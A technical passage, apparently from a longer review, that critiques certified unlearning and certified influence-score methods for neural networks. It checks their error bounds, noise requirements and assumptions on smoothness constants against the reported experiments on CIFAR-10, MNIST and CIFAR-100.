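Let D be the distance between the original parameters θ̂ and the retrained parameters θ*. If the gradient of the retained loss is zero at θ*, the error of the damped Newton step is

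(H_R + λI)⁻¹ ∫₀¹ [H_R + λI − ∇²R(θ̂ + t(θ* − θ̂))] (θ̂ − θ*) dt.

The matrix in brackets has norm at most λ + MtD, where λ comes from the damping and MtD from the change in the Hessian. Let λ_min be the smallest eigenvalue of H_R. The error is then at most (λ + MD/2)D/(λ + λ_min). Both models lie in the ball, so D is at most 2C and the bound becomes

2C(λ + MC)/(λ + λ_min).

A fuller version of the bound allows for a leftover gradient, such as one at the boundary of the ball. It also accounts for the error of LiSSA, a method that estimates the inverse Hessian from random samples of the data. The bound depends on β through this error.

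Zhang and colleagues compared the fuller bound with the actual distance to a retrained network on CIFAR-10, with C = 20:

| Damping λ | Error bound | Measured error | Measured error without the norm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.5 | 46.9 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.2 | 46.8 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 26.2 | 46.7 |
| 1,000 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 46.7 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.2 | 46.7 |

The bound falls about 800-fold as the damping rises, while the measured error barely changes.

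### The bound is no better than leaving the model alone

As λ grows, the basic bound approaches 2C, the diameter of the ball. Any two models in the ball are at most 2C apart, so the original model satisfies this limit without an update. The basic bound exceeds 2C whenever λ_min is less than MC. Here 2C is 40, and the lowest value in the table is 43.8.

Strong damping lowers the bound by shrinking the Newton step. With λ = 10,000, a gradient of length 1 produces a step of about 0.0001, so before noise is added, the "unlearned" model is almost identical to the original. The measured error of 26.2 is therefore essentially the distance between the original model and the retrained one. Weaker damping did not bring the estimate any closer to the retrained model.

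The numbers have two further problems. The five bounds fit the published formula with a λ_min of about 0.1, which would mean the calculation assumed no negative curvature. The proof in the appendix also includes a factor of λ + β in the LiSSA term that the formula in the main text omits. With that factor, the term no longer shrinks as λ grows, and the bound at λ = 10,000 would be about 2,700 instead of 43.8.

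Even with a bound of 43.8, a certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 212 in every parameter. A more exact noise formula lowers this to about 163. The trained parameter vector has length at most 20, while in a network with a million parameters, noise of 212 per parameter would have a total length of about 212,000 and would erase what the model had learned.

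Output perturbation is simpler and needs slightly less noise, about 194, for the same guarantee. It limits the length of the parameter vector to C and adds noise based on the distance 2C, without using a Newton step, the Hessian or smoothness constants such as M.

### What the certificate means when β and M are guesses

The CIFAR-10 experiments used noise of 0.001 per parameter, about 212,000 times less than the calculation above requires. Zhang and colleagues chose a noise level that preserved accuracy, then calculated the certificate it would support. They report values of ε between 100 and 5,000, with δ between 0.1 and 1. At ε = 100, the definition allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10⁴³.

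The true values of ε would be far higher, because the simple noise formula does not apply when ε is large, as the paper acknowledges. With noise of 0.001, two centers 43.8 apart are separated by 43,800 standard deviations, and the exact condition requires an ε of nearly a billion. With the measured distance of 26.2 instead of the bound, it would still require an ε of about 340 million.

The experiments also set β and M to 1 as hyperparameters, because usable upper bounds are intractable for real networks. Zhang and colleagues reply that this doesn't affect the soundness of the theorem and only makes the calculated certification level imprecise. They are right that the theorem is sound, but it assumes the constants are valid, and a person whose data has been deleted needs to know whether they are.

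A measurement in the same paper shows that β = 1 is too small for the MNIST network. The norm of the Hessian averaged 12.1 over random batches, whereas β = 1 would limit it to 1. Underestimating β makes the certificate too optimistic, which is worse than making it imprecise.

The practical tests are more favorable, though mixed. The method ran more than ten times faster than retraining, and attacks to detect deleted CIFAR-10 images had 78.0% accuracy, compared with 79.8% against the retrained model. But the model's F1 score on the deleted images was 87.8, almost the same as the original model's 88.0, while retraining lowered it to 82.7. These results vary by several points between seeds. They measure forgetting only in these networks and do not replace the missing constants.

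### Known constants and measured constants

Certificates are better justified for linear models, whose constants we can calculate. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) uses quasi-self-concordance, which bounds the third derivative of the loss in terms of the second. The same property keeps the Hessian stable when we train only the last layer with logistic loss. The method also shapes the noise to match the Hessian instead of adding the same amount in every direction. Its examples are logistic and exponential regression with a suitable convex penalty.

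*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) also assumes convexity, but suggests that its results could extend to some non-convex losses. The retrained minimum would have to stay in the same basin as the original, and the loss would have to be strongly convex throughout that basin. Retraining a deep network from scratch can lead to a different basin, and the loss has flat directions, so it is not strongly convex.

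Another option is to estimate the constants near the model. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, take several damped Newton steps and limit each one to a region where the quadratic approximation seems reliable. They estimate β in each region by power iteration. If the loss there has curvature of at least μ, the distance to the retrained model after T steps is at most

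√(2/μ) · (1 − cμ/β)^(T/2) · √(excess loss at the start),

where c is at most 1 and depends on the quality of the steps. M does not appear, because the method keeps minimizing the retained loss instead of relying on one extrapolation.

The bound shrinks slowly when μ is much smaller than β. With μ = 0.01, β = 200 and c = 1, halving it takes about 28,000 steps. Power iteration gives only a lower bound on β in the region, so the limit on the distance is not proven. Guo and Cao assume the curvature floor only at the points their method visits, but the proof also requires it at the retrained model.

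When the deletions were biased toward certain kinds of data, the method worked better in practice than that of Zhang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, its F1 score was 3.2 points below that of retraining, while theirs was 9.3 points below.

### Noisy fine-tuning without smoothness constants

The method in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) does not use β or M. If the original parameter vector is longer than C₀, the method first shortens it to that length. It then fine-tunes on the retained data, limiting each gradient to length C₁ and adding Gaussian noise after every step.

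To see why this works, suppose we run the same procedure from the original model and from a retrained one. The two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Clipping ensures that the gradients of the two runs differ by at most 2C₁ for any loss, even one with ReLU kinks, so we don't need β to bound the difference. With learning rate γ, the gap between the models therefore grows by at most 2γC₁ per step.

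The noise at each of the T steps has to hide an equal share of the total gap, which leads to a variance of

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) (C₀ + γC₁T)² / (ε²T).

The noise needed per step is smallest at T = C₀/(γC₁). With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, γ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that means 200 steps, each adding noise of about 29 per parameter. Output perturbation would add noise of 194 once. If nothing removes the noise from the 200 steps, it accumulates to about 407, and a clipped gradient step can remove little of it because it moves the whole parameter vector by at most 0.1.

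Strong weight decay keeps the noise from building up, but the theorem for that version requires the learning rate times the weight decay to be between ½ and 1, so each step removes more than half of every weight. In one CIFAR-10 run, the listed settings halve the weights at each of 30 steps, leaving about a billionth of their original values. Accuracy fell to almost zero, then overtook that of retraining after about one pass of ordinary fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that the model still held useful information, but very little of the original weights can have survived.

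The main experiments removed a random 10% of the data from networks with about 4,000 parameters for MNIST and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. All the results met ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The table shows how many passes through the CIFAR-10 data each method needed:

| Target accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation, then fine-tuning | Noisy fine-tuning with clipped gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
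| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

Noisy fine-tuning needed 33% fewer passes than retraining at the lowest target, 44% fewer at the middle one and 23% fewer at the highest. With a frozen ResNet-18 trained on public images and a small trainable network on top, the method reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 32 passes, while retraining took 34. Koloskova and colleagues expect larger models to be harder, because the total length of the noise grows with the number of parameters.

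This is still progress on the problem of unknown constants. Some earlier methods for non-convex losses need β to set the noise level, and one needs noise that grows exponentially with β. Training with differential privacy from the start also avoids smoothness constants, but its noise must grow with the number of examples that people may later delete. In the CIFAR-100 test, this approach never exceeded 20% accuracy, even with ε = 50.

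### Why a worst-case certificate saves little work

In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further steps. They also prove that the existing analysis requires a minimum amount of noise per step, however many steps the method takes, though a different proof might allow less noise.

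They also give a more general argument. The certificate covers every starting point in the ball, including random weights. Suppose noisy fine-tuning from a trained model fails to reach some accuracy with probability p. Starting from random weights, it then fails with probability at most

e^ε p + 2δ.

With ε = 1 and p = 1%, this is about 2.7%. The same procedure would therefore train a good model from scratch almost as reliably, in the same number of steps. If the procedure were much faster than retraining, it could be used to retrain models faster.

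Ordinary fine-tuning after the noisy steps does not weaken the guarantee, so the argument also covers the final accuracy. Random weights put through the same procedure should do nearly as well as the original model. The savings in the table may therefore come from a better starting point for training rather than from anything the original model had learned.

Dolgova and Stich respond with a weaker guarantee, replacing the diameter of the ball with an estimate of how far apart the original and retrained models usually are. They also add noise to one block of parameters at a time, which leaves σ unchanged but disturbs less of the model at each step. When they deleted one CIFAR-10 class, their method reached 83.4% test accuracy in 0.85 minutes, compared with 86.1% in 46 minutes for retraining.

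The accuracy is much better, but the certificate again depends on a measured quantity, a distance that Dolgova and Stich estimate from ten pairs of training runs with matched random choices. Even if all ten distances fall below the chosen value, we can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of future pairs will exceed it, which is far above δ = 0.00001. They accordingly describe the guarantee as conditional on the distance.

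### Certifying the stability of influence scores

People who use influence scores may also want to know whether the scores would stay about the same if the training data changed slightly. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, put an interval around each score. They measure a change in the data by its Wasserstein distance r, the average distance data points have to move to turn one dataset into the other. Moving 1% of the data a distance of 5 gives r = 0.05.

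For convex models, their interval is

score ± rK, with an error of order r².

The score changes at a rate S(z) when the data shifts toward a point z. K is the most that S(z) can change per unit of movement in z, so it depends on smoothness in the input as well as in θ.

Let u, v and w be H⁻¹ times the gradients of the test example, the training example and z. The published formula is

S(z) = uᵀ(H_z − H)v + wᵀH_test v + uᵀH_i w,

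where H_z, H_test and H_i are the Hessians of the losses on z, the test example and the training example. The first term reflects the change in H when z gets more weight. The other two reflect the change in the gradients as the parameters move.

But the formula omits the change in H as the parameters move. The missing term can be as large as M‖u‖‖v‖‖w‖. With gradients of length 1, β = 0.25, M = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, it can reach 100,000, while each of the other three terms is at most 2,500. The remaining error is therefore of order r², as claimed, only if the Hessian does not depend on θ, as with a quadratic loss. The algorithm also estimates K from pairs of training points, which gives only a lower bound on K.

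### Why the direct extension to deep networks fails

Because a small change in the data can send a deep network to a different minimum, Li and colleagues switch to TRAK's linear approximation of the network. Each example has a feature vector φ, the gradient of the network's output, and the score is

φ_testᵀ Q⁻¹ φᵢ,

where Q is the average of φφᵀ over the training data plus a small damping term.

Inverting Q brings back the problem of flat directions. Suppose Q has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.0001, and the test features in those directions are 1 and 0.01. Changing the training example's first feature by 0.01 changes the score by 0.01, but the same change in its second feature changes it by 1. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the largest eigenvalue of Q was 271,000 times the smallest. The bound on sensitivity was 77 million per unit of ordinary distance, and the intervals were too wide to certify the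 order of any pair of scores.

### A different way of measuring changes in the data

To fix this, Li and colleagues measure the distance between two examples as

√((φ − φ′)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (φ − φ′)).

In the example above, the two feature changes now have lengths of 0.01 and 1, so each changes the score by 1 per unit of distance.

The new bound on sensitivity follows from rescaling the features to ψ = Q^(−1/2)φ. The score is then the dot product of ψ_test and ψᵢ. Giving more weight to a point z changes Q, which contributes −(ψ_testᵀψ_z)(ψ_zᵀψᵢ) to the rate of change of the score. If no ψ is longer than R, moving z by one unit changes this product by at most

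2R ‖ψ_test‖ ‖ψᵢ‖.

The squared length of ψ is the example's self-influence, also called its leverage. The bound does not require β or M because it holds the features fixed.

With this metric, the sensitivity bound fell 76-fold to 1.01 million, and the method certified the order of 68.7% of pairs, up from none. Li and colleagues call these the first useful certified bounds for attribution in neural networks.

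However, the two percentages describe different guarantees. A radius of 0.01 in ordinary distance allows either feature in the example to change by 0.01, but in the new metric it allows the second feature to change by only 0.0001. Part of the improvement therefore comes from excluding the changes that were hardest to certify.

The certified changes must also be very small. The trained part of the model has 5,130 parameters, and the average self-influence cannot exceed that number. Typical examples therefore have a rescaled length of at most about 72, so unrelated ones can be about 100 apart. Replacing one of the 50,000 training images then gives r = 0.002, which widens a score's interval by about 2,000 in each direction, while even a typical example's score with itself is at most about 5,130.

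Test examples that differ greatly from the training data have very high self-influence, so their intervals should be wide. The algorithm caps the self-influence of a test example at twice the highest value in the training data. When the cap applies, the interval is narrower than the theorem requires and the guarantee does not cover that example, although Li and colleagues call the cap conservative.

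Self-influence can help find corrupted labels even without the certificate. After Li and colleagues corrupted 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the 20% of examples with the highest self-influence included 94.1% of the corrupted ones.

The largest remaining assumption is that the features do not change with the data. The experiment met it by training only the final linear layer of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, so the result does not cover a network trained end to end. In such a network, a change in the data would change θ, and therefore φ and Q, and bounding that effect would again require a limit on how fast the network's gradients change. The intervals also describe only the stability of TRAK scores, and a stable score can still be a poor prediction of the effect of retraining.
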